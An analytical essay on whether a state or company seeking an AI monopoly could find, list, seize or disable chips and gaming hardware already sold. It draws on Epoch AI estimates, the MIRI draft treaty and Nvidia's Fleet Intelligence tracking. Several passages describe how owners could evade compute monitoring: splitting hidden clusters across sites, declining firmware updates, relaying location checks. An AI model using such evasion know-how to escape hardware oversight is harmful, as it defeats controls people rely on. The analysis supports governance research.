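# Existing chips and consumer hardware as an enforcement problem for an AI monopoly

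## Why chips already sold are a separate problem

Developers train and run advanced AI systems on specialised chips, and a handful of firms make nearly all of the best ones, so people who want to restrict AI usually focus on chips. The United States limits exports of advanced chips to China, and researchers have drafted treaties that would track each new chip from the factory to the data centre. But limits on new chips don't affect the hundreds of millions of processors that people and companies already own and that can do some AI work. Anyone who wanted to restrict AI permanently would need a separate plan for those.

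The problem is hardest for a monopolist, meaning a single state, company or coalition that holds a decisive lead in AI and tries to stop everyone else from ever matching it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called such a lead a "decisive strategic advantage". The post *Decisive Economic Advantage* explains his term as a lead so large that the actor holding it could prevent others from catching up and shape the future by its own values. RAND, an American research organisation, has modelled a related economic idea, in which capability, deployment and reinvestment feed one another until rivals can no longer close the gap through policy or competition. A leader in that position can keep pulling away without taking anything from anyone. A monopolist also wants to keep everyone else from catching up, so it has to concern itself with the hardware they own.

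We can only guess whether a real leader would try this. A post on the forum LessWrong, *the perpetual technological cage*, assumes that the first country to build superintelligence will make sure others cannot follow, and compares this to the first nuclear powers setting up non-proliferation treaties. The comparison is weaker than it looks, since India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea also have nuclear weapons. Hardly anyone has worked through the problem in detail from the monopolist's side. Most of the useful evidence comes from people who want to halt AI for everybody or enforce export controls, and it needs some adapting to apply to a monopolist.

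### Why plans to control AI centre on chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) is an early full statement of the case for governing AI through chips. AI developers also need data, algorithms and skilled people, but data and algorithms are information. Once someone publishes them, anybody can copy them, and deleting the original does not remove the copies. Chips are physical objects, and the paper lists four properties that make them governable.

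AI chips are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, a data-centre chip from the American firm Nvidia, draws more than 25 megawatts excluding cooling, and the buildings that hold such clusters can cover several football fields. Chips are also excludable, because whoever holds one can keep others from using it. They are quantifiable, because an inspector can count them and look up their speed, which nobody can do with researchers' talent. Few firms make them. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90 per cent of the contract market for the most advanced chips. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds, and Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs, the type of chip that does most AI work).

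Of these properties, only countability survives a sale intact, and an inspector has to find a chip before counting it. The narrow supply chain no longer matters once a chip has left the factory. The power to exclude passes to the buyer, who is now the one able to turn the chip off. Detectability depends mostly on chips being clustered. The power draw and heat of 20,000 chips in one hall reveal them, but the same 20,000 spread over as many houses would probably go unnoticed.

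This is consistent with Sastry and colleagues, who discuss only data-centre chips and recommend leaving consumer hardware out of any controls, partly to protect privacy. They estimate that data-centre AI chips were fewer than one in 400,000 of all the chips made in 2022. That narrow target helps a regulator worried about the largest models, but a monopolist also has to worry about the other chips.

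### FLOP, speed, and the difference between training and running

The work that goes into a model is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single piece of arithmetic such as a multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, according to the estimate that Sastry and colleagues use. Computing speed is measured in H100-equivalents, where one is the speed of a single H100 chip, or about 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. At that speed, one H100 would need about 640 years to do the arithmetic behind GPT-4. A cluster of 20,000 would need about twelve days, or nearly forty if the chips spend only 30 per cent of their capacity on useful work, which is a common assumption.

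That computation is training, the work that creates or changes a model. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the hardware for training a frontier model at 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs. It puts the hardware for inference, the computation that runs the finished model, at a single cluster of only a few GPUs for one copy.

Open-weight models complicate enforcement because people who could never have trained one can still download it. An open-weight model has public parameters (the numbers that training sets), so anyone with enough memory can run it. Barnett puts the top open models at around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external drive.

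### Control of factories reaches only new chips

A monopolist with full control of TSMC, ASML and the few companies that make the memory for AI chips would decide who receives each new chip. The installed base, meaning all the working chips and devices already sold, would stay where it is and keep working. It would shrink only as hardware failed or owners scrapped it.

Plans that act through chip production share this limit. Sastry and colleagues discuss a "compute reserve", in which governments buy most or all of the best new chips and release them to the market at a chosen pace. They note that this could slow progress but would not change access to existing chips. Controls built into the hardware have a similar problem. Unless they can be retrofitted, they arrive only with new chips, and people go on using the old ones while the new ones spread. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*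 (Ansari, 2026) repeats an estimate that on-chip meters and locks need 18 months to four years of development and then about four more years to spread widely enough.

Barnett judges that tracking new production is "considerably easier" than tracking chips that firms have already sold and distributed. He offers no measurement for this, but it is clearly because chips come from a few factories and go to a very large number of buyers.

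One objection to tracking down chips already sold is that new chips will soon far exceed them in total computing speed. If the world's total computing speed doubled every year and every new chip went to a controlled site, the old uncontrolled chips would make up about 3 per cent of the total after five years. The best-developed reply to this objection is in a draft treaty.

### What a treaty to halt AI can teach about a monopoly

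In November 2025 four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that regards superintelligence built with present methods as a threat to human survival, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains a complete draft agreement. They want a coalition led by the United States and China to stop anyone from building AI far smarter than humans until it can be done safely, which they think might take decades. Their draft would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP; GPT-4 used twenty times that much. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. States would have to declare any set of chips above 16 H100-equivalents, which could include a few servers in an office.

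The draft has separate articles for existing and new chips. Scher and colleagues justify the one on existing chips by arguing that risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. In the example above, the old chips have fallen to 3 per cent of the world's capacity. Apart from breakages, they can still do as many operations a second as on the first day, so if that was enough to train something dangerous then, it still is.

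That argument carries over to a monopoly unchanged. So does the difficulty of finding chips, which are as small and as scattered whoever is looking for them. (Barnett is one of the four authors of the draft, so his agreement with it on these points is not independent confirmation.)

The MIRI scheme relies on cooperation that a monopolist would be unlikely to get. In that scheme, each state searches its own territory, using its own police, sales records and reporting laws, and then lets the others inspect the result. Countries have a reason to join because members keep their chips and may continue running existing models under supervision. Under a monopoly, the searches would be meant to hold back the states being searched, which would give those states a strong reason to hide hardware. Barnett thinks that pressure or the threat of force could manage a small number of non-complying states,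 but that enough untracked hardware inside them could make tracking infeasible. He also expects that states might stockpile chips if they see a prohibition coming. A monopolist's rivals would have a stronger motive to stockpile than the parties to a treaty that binds everyone.

Enforcement is easier for a monopolist in one respect, because it has to satisfy only itself that no chips are hidden. Scher and colleagues devote much of their effort to mutual suspicion between superpowers, since each will assume that the other is hiding chips.

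But the monopolist starts from the situation the treaty is meant to prevent. Under a halt that comes in time, nobody has trained a catastrophically dangerous model, so most of the job is supervising the large clusters that could train one. Barnett stresses that control becomes much harder once such a model exists. The model can run on a small cluster, its owner cannot prove to others that every copy is gone, and controls have to cover inference as well as training. The monopolist holds its lead because it has built such a model or is about to. A single theft of the weights would make many small machines abroad a concern, including machines that could never have trained the model.

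### Four possible responses

Faced with the installed base, the monopolist could list it, take it back, disable it or leave it alone.

A list would record where each chip is and who holds it. It succeeds if the chips missing from it are too few to matter, which is hard to establish because nobody has counted them. Whether 99 per cent coverage is enough depends on what the remaining 1 per cent can do. A list does not stop anyone from using a chip, but it makes the other measures possible. Scher and colleagues point out that, with current technology, inspectors cannot check what a chip is doing without first knowing where it is.

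Taking chips back could mean buying them, seizing them or moving them into guarded buildings. The monopolist needs physical control of the chips, which doesn't require owning or using them. Scher and colleagues would let the owners of small clusters keep their chips after a move to a monitored data centre and work on them remotely, as cloud customers already do. A monopolist could allow the same if it controlled access to the building. Its options depend on whether it is a company or a state, because a company can offer to buy chips but needs a state's backing to search a warehouse.

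Disabling would leave the hardware where it is but stop it from working, or at least from doing AI work. Its appeal is that it is the only measure that might reach chips nobody has located. To succeed, it has to keep a chip off even when the holder wants it on and has physical access and plenty of time to work on it. Scher and colleagues doubt that remote methods would hold up under those conditions. An owner could, for example, decline to update the firmware, the built-in software that operates the chip.

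The residual stock is the hardware these efforts miss. The monopolist will have left some of it alone by choice, because searching homes for graphics cards doesn't seem worth the effort, and some because its search failed. In either case, the policy succeeds only if the residual stock is safe to leave.

### Two meanings of "safe to leave alone"

In the strict sense, the residual stock of chips is safe if nobody can use it to train a dangerous system from scratch, modify an existing model into one, or run a finished one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the possibility that a little extra training could make a model dangerous, in which case the dangerous amount of computing power would be low. The stock may therefore be too small for one route but large enough for another that needs far less computing power.

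On this strict meaning, Scher and colleagues are right that the absolute quantity matters rather than the share. They also use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold a year, so a stock of chips that is harmless today could become dangerous even if nobody adds to it.

In the looser sense, someone could build or run a dangerous system on the leftover hardware, and the question is whether the monopolist could withstand the result. The objection about shares applies again here, because the rival's system now has to be compared with the monopolist's own. Sastry and colleagues draw a similar distinction when they say that the damage from cheaper training depends on whether relative or absolute capability matters more. As long as more computing power keeps producing better models, the few actors with the most of it will have the best models,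 and they could use that advantage for defence, for instance against cyberattacks or engineered diseases.

A lead in AI could decide a war between two armies, but that tells us little about whether it would stop a small group that has no army to lose and needs to succeed only once. Situational Awareness' *the free world must prevail*, an essay on AI and national power, claims that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technical edge over Iraq in 1991, when the coalition lost 292 dead and Iraq lost tens of thousands. Scher and colleagues expect some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, to favour the attacker, and they add that a defence that eventually works may still come too late.

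A leader might also withstand every attack and still lose its monopoly because others have developed advanced AI. The rival systems to watch would be those able to do AI research. Barnett warns that such models could rapidly improve algorithms through inference alone, without a large training cluster that could be detected. A leader that only wants to avoid defeat can perhaps tolerate quite a lot of leftover hardware, but one that insists on keeping its monopoly can tolerate it only while the systems running on it stay far behind and have no way of catching up.

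## How much hardware exists and who holds it

A monopolist deciding which chips to go after would want to know how many there are, how fast they are and who holds them. Estimates are fairly good for AI accelerators, the chips designed mainly for AI work and sold for data centres. They are much rougher for consumer hardware, meaning the graphics cards, personal computers, consoles and phones that can also do some AI work. Market researchers count some of these devices, but anyone estimating their total computing speed has to guess how fast the average device is.

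### AI accelerators

The most complete public count comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing power behind AI. In January 2026, its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put cumulative AI chip sales at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. In May, its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimated that the total had reached about 20 million by the end of 2025. The estimates differ partly because the January figures for Nvidia and Google stopped around the start of November.

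Fewer chips were running than had been sold. About 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if a chip takes three months to go from sale to operation, or about 12 million if it takes six. A monopolist should probably plan around the larger number sold, because an owner can hide a chip that is still in its box.

Epoch AI's table of chip sales by model and quarter, which runs to late 2025, covers roughly 20 million chips with a combined speed of about 18 million H100-equivalents. The two numbers are close only by coincidence, since speed varies widely between models. Nvidia's B200 and B300, from its Blackwell generation, each count as about 2.5 H100s, while its H20, a weakened chip for the Chinese market, counts as 0.15 and Google's TPU v5e as 0.2. The B200 and B300 make up about one in eight chips in the table but supply more than a third of the speed, so a monopolist that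 targeted the newest models first would capture a much larger share of the speed than of the chips.

The stock is growing quickly. Epoch AI fitted a trend to quarterly sales and found growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. That period includes an exceptional 2023, when sales rose about sixfold after ChatGPT appeared. A later Epoch analysis, from October 2026, estimates that quarterly additions have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024.

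The stock tripled to about 20 million H100-equivalents in 2025, so about 13 million were sold that year. If sales in 2026 are 2.5 times as large, the total will reach roughly 53 million by the end of the year. If the stock triples again, it will reach roughly 60 million. Shipments of Google's TPUs are one piece of evidence for the lower growth rate. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the American chip designer Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 2.5 times the 0.8 million in Epoch's table for the same quarter of 2025.

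### How reliable the count is

Chip companies do not consistently publish how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates the number from revenue. Its *Methodology* for chip sales explains how it does this for Nvidia, which accounts for over 60 per cent of the total. Epoch divides the AI computing revenue that Nvidia reports each quarter among chip models, using what Nvidia's executives said on earnings calls. It then divides each model's revenue by an estimated price. The H100 and its successor, the H200, sold for about $25,000 to $30,000 each on average, and Blackwell chips sold for more.

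Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million H100s and H200s and 6 million Blackwell GPUs outside China. He was counting the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell package separately, so the Blackwell total was 3 million chips. Epoch's model, which can be checked against these totals, gives 4.3 million H100s and H200s and 2.54 million Blackwell chips. An inspector comparing sales records with installed servers could easily be off by a factor of two if one count uses packages and the other uses pieces of silicon.

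The estimates for other makers rest on less evidence. Google doesn't sell most of its chips, so Epoch AI estimates what Google pays Broadcom for them and divides by a price per chip estimated from the cost of the parts. Epoch is least confident in its figures for Amazon's Trainium chips. Its *AI Chip Sales* gives most estimates a 90 per cent range of about 1.5 times in either direction. If every estimate were wrong by that much in the same direction, the estimated total of 20 million could be as low as 13 million or as high as 30 million. Some of the errors should cancel out, so the uncertainty in the total is probably smaller.

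Epoch also defines the H100-equivalent a little differently, comparing chips by their speed at 8-bit precision, while the MIRI researchers' unit uses 16-bit. This affects gaming cards more than data centres, where the total hardly changes because most accelerators, like the H100, run about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16.

Epoch's data start in 2022 for Nvidia, around the beginning of 2023 for Google and in 2024 for the rest. They leave out some smaller makers, Nvidia's chips for self-driving cars and the L40, a cheaper data-centre card. They also include chips that owners have since retired, which inflates the total. Epoch argues that none of this changes the total much, because recent sales are so much larger than earlier ones.

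That is a good argument for measuring the AI industry's computing power. It is weaker for a monopolist, for whom the absolute quantity outside its control can matter more than the share. One analyst forecast that Nvidia would sell $2 billion to $3 billion worth of L40s in 2023. At an assumed price of $10,000, that would be 200,000 to 300,000 cards that Epoch counts as zero. Epoch's count also omits the A100s that Nvidia sold in 2020 and 2021, many of which may still work.

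### Graphics cards, consoles and phones

The usual source for graphics card numbers is Jon Peddie Research, a market-research firm that counts the add-in boards people fit into desktop computers. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Now Controls Over 90% Of PC Graphics Card Market* (2026) reports the firm's forecast of an installed base of 172 million cards in 2028. It also gives sales of 11.48 million cards in the last quarter of 2025 and a decline of 5.9 per cent a year between 2024 and 2028. If the decline refers to the installed base, about 219 million cards were installed in 2024. It may refer to yearly sales instead, in which case the article gives no figure for today's stock.

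The forecast of 172 million cards may well undercount the hardware a monopolist would have to account for. It equals less than four years of sales at the pace of late 2025, and graphics cards often last longer. The firm may be counting only cards in use and leaving out those in cupboards and second-hand shops, which someone could still plug in. Its count of add-in boards also excludes the graphics chips in laptops. Peddie attributes part of the market's decline to powerful new notebooks and to processors with built-in graphics, so some of the decline comes from people buying other AI-capable hardware.

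HotHardware also says Nvidia has 94 per cent of the cards in the wild, but that figure must refer to new sales. It was 84 per cent a year earlier, and a stock this large could not turn over so quickly. AMD, Nvidia's main rival, has a larger share of the cards already in people's homes than of new sales, so a monopolist with Nvidia's full cooperation would still have to deal with tens of millions of cards from another maker.

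Consoles and phones add many more devices. Sony had sold more than 80 million PlayStation 5 consoles by mid-2025. Apple said in January 2025 that it had 2.35 billion active devices, including phones, tablets, watches and computers. Converting that total into H100-equivalents would require a breakdown by device, because an Apple Watch is no use for training a model, while a top Mac Studio has had up to 512 gigabytes of memory, more than six H100s combined.

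### Converting gaming cards into H100-equivalents

Chipmakers publish enough specifications to convert a card by speed or by memory, and the two results can differ a lot. The comparison below uses two Nvidia gaming cards. The RTX 4090 was the fastest of its generation when it came out in 2022, and the RTX 3060 is a cheaper and far more common card from 2021.

| Device | 16-bit operations a second | Speed in H100-equivalents | Memory | Memory in H100-equivalents |
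|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 trillion | 1 | 80 GB | 1 |
| RTX 4090 | about 165 trillion | 0.17 | 24 GB | 0.30 |
| RTX 3060 | about 25 trillion | 0.026 | 12 GB | 0.15 |

One H100 matches six RTX 4090s or nearly forty RTX 3060s in speed, but only a little over three 4090s or about seven 3060s in memory. Gaming cards therefore look more useful for running a large model, which has to fit in memory, than for training one.

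The MIRI draft counts a set of chips as a covered cluster if it exceeds 16 H100-equivalents in either speed or memory. If an inspector applied that rule to gaming cards, 96 RTX 4090s would reach the limit by speed, but only 54 would reach it by memory. For the RTX 3060, the numbers are about 620 by speed and 107 by memory, and a big internet café could have 107 gaming computers.

By the same arithmetic, the 172 million cards would have the combined speed of about 4.4 million H100s if they were all RTX 3060s, and nearly 29 million if they were all RTX 4090s. The actual total is probably much closer to the lower figure. Cards in the RTX 3060's class have long taken most of the top places in Valve's monthly survey of the hardware used by customers of Steam, its online games shop. People also still use older cards that are slower than any of these.

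It seems fair to guess that the average gaming card is equivalent to 3 to 6 per cent of an H100. The stock of gaming cards would then equal 5 to 10 million H100s, a quarter to a half of the total for accelerators sold by the end of 2025. The average card would have to reach about 12 per cent for the stock to match those accelerators. The 80 million PlayStations, at around 2 per cent each, would add about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, although they normally run only software that Sony has approved.

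These figures depend on how one measures speed. Epoch's total uses 8-bit arithmetic, on which both gaming cards do relatively better, and that measure roughly doubles the estimate for the cards to 10 to 20 million H100-equivalents. Depending on the measure, the cards could therefore have anywhere from a quarter of the computing power of 2025's accelerators, which was 20 million H100-equivalents, to the same amount. By the end of 2026, with perhaps 50 to 60 million H100-equivalents in accelerators, the cards would be clearly behind on either measure.

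The cards compare better by memory. With 8 gigabytes each, a common amount on cheaper cards, 172 million cards would hold as much memory as 17 million H100s. With 12 gigabytes each, they would match 26 million H100s. Measuring by memory also changes the accelerator total, because newer chips have more memory than the H100. The H200, for example, has 141 gigabytes.

These figures are sums of the peak speeds of cards in separate homes, so they give an upper limit on what the cards could do together and are a poor guide to what anyone could do in practice. Still, there is enough consumer hardware to matter, so gaming cards are safe to leave alone only if they are hard to combine or individually too weak.

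### Who owns the accelerators

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google has about a quarter of the world total, or 5 million H100-equivalents, and Meta has about a tenth.

They rent much of this computing power to others. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly use chips owned by cloud companies. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents available, between 10 and 15 per cent of the computing power running worldwide. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the worldwide total. The rest goes to recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see, and to many smaller AI companies and cloud customers.

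The share of the stock that others hold therefore depends on who the monopolist is. A company in OpenAI's position would have had to deal with 85 to 90 per cent of the world's running accelerators, including many owned by the companies it rents computing power from. The five hyperscalers acting together would have had to deal with 29 per cent, or about 6 million H100-equivalents.

For a state, the relevant division is by territory. Epoch's customs-based estimates from October 2026 put 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. If those shares held for the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 5.6 million would have been outside the United States, 2 million of them in China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers (2025)* found a similar pattern in a set of known AI supercomputers,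 with about 75 per cent of the performance in the United States and 15 per cent in China. An American government seeking a monopoly would therefore start with legal power over most of the stock, while any other state would start with most of it abroad.

The ownership figures are less certain than the sales figures. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership derives them mainly by dividing up revenue. Nvidia says that its five largest customers account for a little over half of its data-centre sales, and Epoch splits that share among them using analysts' estimates. The analyst firm Omdia estimated that in 2024 Microsoft bought 485,000 of Nvidia's AI chips, Meta 224,000, Amazon 196,000, Google 169,000 and Oracle 125,000. The hyperscalers' share of all computing power is higher than their share of Nvidia's sales because Google and Amazon also own chips they design for themselves.

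Epoch puts chips it cannot assign to a particular owner in a group called "Other", for which it has no full breakdown. The group includes smaller cloud companies and presumably many businesses and universities. Epoch also makes no explicit estimate of chips smuggled into mainland China, although its trade analysis is consistent with more than $3 billion worth having gone through Malaysia. A monopolist could account for the 71 per cent held by the hyperscalers by contacting a few companies, but the least-known owners are in the remainder.

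### Large sites and small clusters

Most accelerators are in large data centres, for reasons of engineering and cost. A company training a big model needs thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, which works best over short, fast links. Nvidia's most common Blackwell product is a rack of 72 chips that costs about $3 million. The chips alone can draw about 100 kilowatts if they are B300s, which use up to 1,400 watts each. Most buyers don't have a building that can power and cool even a handful of these racks, so they rent from someone who does.

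A graphics card draws images on its owner's screen, so each gamer needs one nearby and has little use for a second. As a result, more than 100 million cards are spread across nearly as many homes, although together they may well have less computing power than the accelerators of five companies.

The largest data centres hold a large share of the world's computing power. Epoch AI tracks 96 sites, and the largest by computing speed is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. The next four are also in the United States, and the five together have about 4.4 million. That is more than a quarter of the computing power running worldwide at the end of 2025, though the world total has grown since then. The 96 sites also vary widely in size, and the five with the most power capacity have about 26 per cent of the group's total.

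Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites in September 2026 and estimated that they held 44 per cent of global AI computing power. A monopolist that secured those sites would have nearly half the world's total. Some of the other 56 per cent is also in large clusters, because Epoch is still adding large sites and its coverage is thinner outside the United States. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the Chinese sites Epoch has studied, has nearly 80,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2. That is nearly four times the size of a 20,000-chip cluster that could do the computation used to train GPT-4 in a matter of weeks.

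The counts are weakest for clusters between a single gaming computer and a large data centre. Epoch finds data centres through satellite images and building permits, which work for buildings that use as much power as a town. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, or perhaps 22 with servers and cooling, which is roughly as much as three home electric car chargers. Fewer of the newer chips are needed to reach the same limit. Seven B200s exceed it, and one full rack exceeds it eleven times over.

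Sales data cannot fill this gap, because they show how many chips a maker sold but not how the buyers grouped them. Even a small part of the stock could form many such clusters. If 1 per cent of the accelerators sold by the end of 2025 were in groups of 16 H100-equivalents, there would be 12,500 clusters.

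## Whether existing chips could be found and listed

The fullest public plan for finding chips already in use is an appendix to the MIRI draft treaty, in which Scher and colleagues rate how useful eleven methods would be against clusters of different sizes. They rate each method twice, once for a government searching its own country and once for foreign inspectors checking that government's work. The table gives the ratings of the main methods for domestic searches, with cluster sizes in H100-equivalents.

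| Method | Smallest cluster for which it is very useful | Smallest cluster for which it is somewhat useful |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reporting | 16 | 16 |
| Inspections | 100 | 16 |
| Interviews and human sources | 100 | 16 |
| Sales records | 1,000 | 16 |
| Satellite and aerial images | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Power monitoring | none | 10,000 |
| Informants | none | 16 |

### What each method can detect

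Mandatory reporting works best because a law can set the reporting threshold at any size. But only owners who obey will report their chips, so a government needs a way to catch the others.

Sales records are the main way to find existing chips. Scher and colleagues would collect several years of them from chip designers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. If a company bought 2,000 chips and declared 500, investigators would know whom to ask about the other 1,500. Chips become harder to trace each time someone resells them, and Barnett points out that smuggled chips may have no formal records at all. An American monopolist could order Nvidia and AMD to hand over their records, but would have more trouble getting Huawei's, which are in China.

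Satellites can pick out sites above about 10,000 H100-equivalents by their size, electrical substations and heat. Ten thousand H100s draw 7 megawatts before counting servers and cooling, but a thousand draw only 0.7 megawatts, less than many ordinary factories. Power monitoring is also less reliable because some industries legitimately use enormous amounts of electricity. Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to every aluminium smelter to make sure nobody has turned one into a data centre.

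An inspector inside a data centre will recognise it at once, but first needs a reason to visit the building. A tip from staff could provide one, since a large site employs researchers, operators and cooling technicians, and any of them might mention an undeclared facility. For clusters of 16 to 100, Scher and colleagues also rate sting operations and monitoring of the black market as very useful, because someone assembling a small hidden cluster may have to buy from strangers.

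They expect informants to come forward because a halt would happen only if many people were already afraid of AI, and they suggest that leaders present reporting as a patriotic duty. In a country that a monopolist was trying to hold back, patriotism would give people a reason to keep quiet, so the monopolist would probably have to pay informants. A bill that the US Senate has passed, described in Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, would give people who report illegal chip exports 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting fines. An informant whose report led to a $100 million fine would get at least $10 million. That might persuade some people to report despite their patriotism, though an informant inside a hostile state would also need to escape safely.

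Scher and colleagues' ratings are fairly loose. They rate sales records as very useful to foreign inspectors for clusters as small as 16 chips, but only somewhat useful to the home government at that size, even though they would give the home government the complete records and foreign inspectors only samples.

In most countries, a monopolist would be a foreign inspector, usually uninvited. Reporting laws and inspections need the local government's help or an occupying army. Without either, the monopolist would have to rely on satellites, power data, the records of any chipmakers it controls, spies and paid informants. These should be enough to find a data center with 10,000 chips, but finding 100 chips in an office basement would depend mostly on luck or a tip.

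### A timetable of judgments

Scher and colleagues also give a timetable in which authorities would be monitoring every cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Clusters of 16 to 100 would take until the end of the second year, and single chips would never be listed.

These dates are the authors' judgments and aren't based on a trial search. They also assume that governments would already be tracking clusters above 1,000 before the agreement took effect.

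The dates in the timetable seem to reflect how fast inspectors would have to work, and they are little evidence that inspectors could work that fast. Scher and colleagues calculate how long a cluster of each size would need to reach 10^24 FLOP, the draft's absolute limit on training. A cluster of 10,000 H100s needs 1.2 days, 1,000 need 11.7 days, 100 need 117 days and 16 need two years. Each deadline falls at about the time a cluster of that size could first break the limit.

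A chart in the appendix shows most of the world's chips coming under monitoring very early, because so many are in large data centres. The chart estimates the number of clusters of each size from a statistical curve fitted to data on known AI supercomputers. At the lower end, the curve is extrapolated to cover clusters of 16 to 100 chips, the part of the stock where records are worst.

### Finding chips and proving that none are missing

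Even if the monopolist listed 99.9 per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, 20,000 would remain unlisted. At 8-bit precision an H100 can do about 1.98 × 10^15 operations a second, and a well-run training job might use half of that. If somebody gathered the unlisted chips in one place, they would perform about 2 × 10^19 operations a second and reach 10^26 FLOP in about 58 days. That total is five times the computation used to train GPT-4 and a hundred times the MIRI limit.

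The list would have to be almost complete. One H100 running this way does about 3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. To keep hidden chips from reaching 10^26 FLOP within a year, the monopolist could miss no more than about 3,200 H100-equivalents, so it would have to list 99.98 per cent of the stock. To keep them below the MIRI limit of 10^24 for a year, it could miss only 32.

Satellites would also have a good chance of spotting a site large enough to hold all the chips. A careful owner would split them up, for instance into 20 sites of 1,000 chips each, and accept slower training.

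Random searches would be an impractical way to find those 20 sites. The United States alone has nearly 6 million commercial buildings. If the 20 sites were among them, inspectors choosing buildings at random would have to search more than 800,000, or about 14 per cent, to have a 95 per cent chance of finding even one. Inspectors would therefore need leads, which are scarcest for the owners the monopolist most wants to find.

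The monopolist would have trouble knowing whether it had found every chip. It would need an independent figure for how many chips there should be, and public estimates are far too imprecise. Epoch AI's figure of 20 million could be wrong by millions, so the monopolist couldn't use it to tell whether 20,000 chips were missing. The manufacturers' own shipping records, with a serial number for each chip, would be far better. A monopolist that controlled Nvidia could compare the serial numbers on its list with those Nvidia had shipped.

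The comparison would show which chips were missing, and the owners would have explanations for them. Some of these would be true, since chips do fail and get scrapped. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price so that they can certify the destruction, but this would only cover chips that break after the scheme begins. If owners had already scrapped just 1 per cent of the stock without paperwork, 200,000 H100-equivalents would be unaccounted for, ten times the hidden stock in the example. The monopolist could not tell which of the missing chips had been scrapped and which were hidden.

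Inspectors may also be unable to reach some chips because, as Barnett points out, states might have large numbers of them in sensitive military data centres and refuse to let anyone track them. Treaty members might settle this by bargaining, but a monopolist would have less to offer. A rival government that meant to keep some of its chips would also most likely put them in a military site.

### Nvidia's tracking software

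Fleet Intelligence, a free service from Nvidia, is the nearest thing to a registry of AI chips in use. Chip owners install a small program, called an agent, on each server, and it sends data on the chips' health, use and configuration to Nvidia's cloud. Nvidia describes the agent as read-only in a technical post of May 2026, so it can't change anything on the machine. Jacobs notes in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that Nvidia cannot use it to turn a chip off.

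On the Blackwell generation and its successor, Vera Rubin, the service also offers attestation, a cryptographic proof of what a chip is and what software it is running. The chip measures its own firmware and configuration and signs the result with a certificate that traces back to Nvidia. Once a day or on request, an Nvidia server compares the measurements with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. A pass is good evidence that the chip is a genuine Nvidia product with unaltered firmware. The agent also runs on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, but without attestation.

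Evidence about location is weaker. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, citing Reuters, reports that Nvidia's software can indicate which country a chip is in. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* says the software estimates this from data on the chip and from network delays. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a server within one millisecond can be at most about 100 kilometres away. The chip's owner cannot make the answer arrive faster than light allows but can delay it, so a slow answer shows very little about where the chip is.

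The method works only if the answer comes from the chip in question. Attestation helps ensure this because the key is inside the chip. Without attestation, as on an H100, an owner could presumably have another machine near the server answer. Nvidia's technical post doesn't explain how the service rules this out.

The service covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs by the end of November 2026, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold about 6.8 million H100s, H200s and Blackwell chips by October 2025. Even a year later, the service would have covered only about 1.5 per cent of that number, and a smaller share of the stock at that time.

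Installing Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service was voluntary at first. Nvidia then required it of cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted partner status, which brings preferred access to chips. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would also require the service from "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States. These companies would use it to show American export officials which chips they have and where, and Nvidia would inspect some sites in person after delivery. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no starting date. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia disclosed no penalties.

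The requirement doesn't cover American owners, or foreign universities and businesses that run their own servers. It also relies on the people who hold the chips to install the agent and leave it running, which a smuggler wouldn't do. A registry like this could still help a monopolist, because investigators wouldn't have to look for chips that report accurately, and if a chip stopped reporting, they would know its last reported location.

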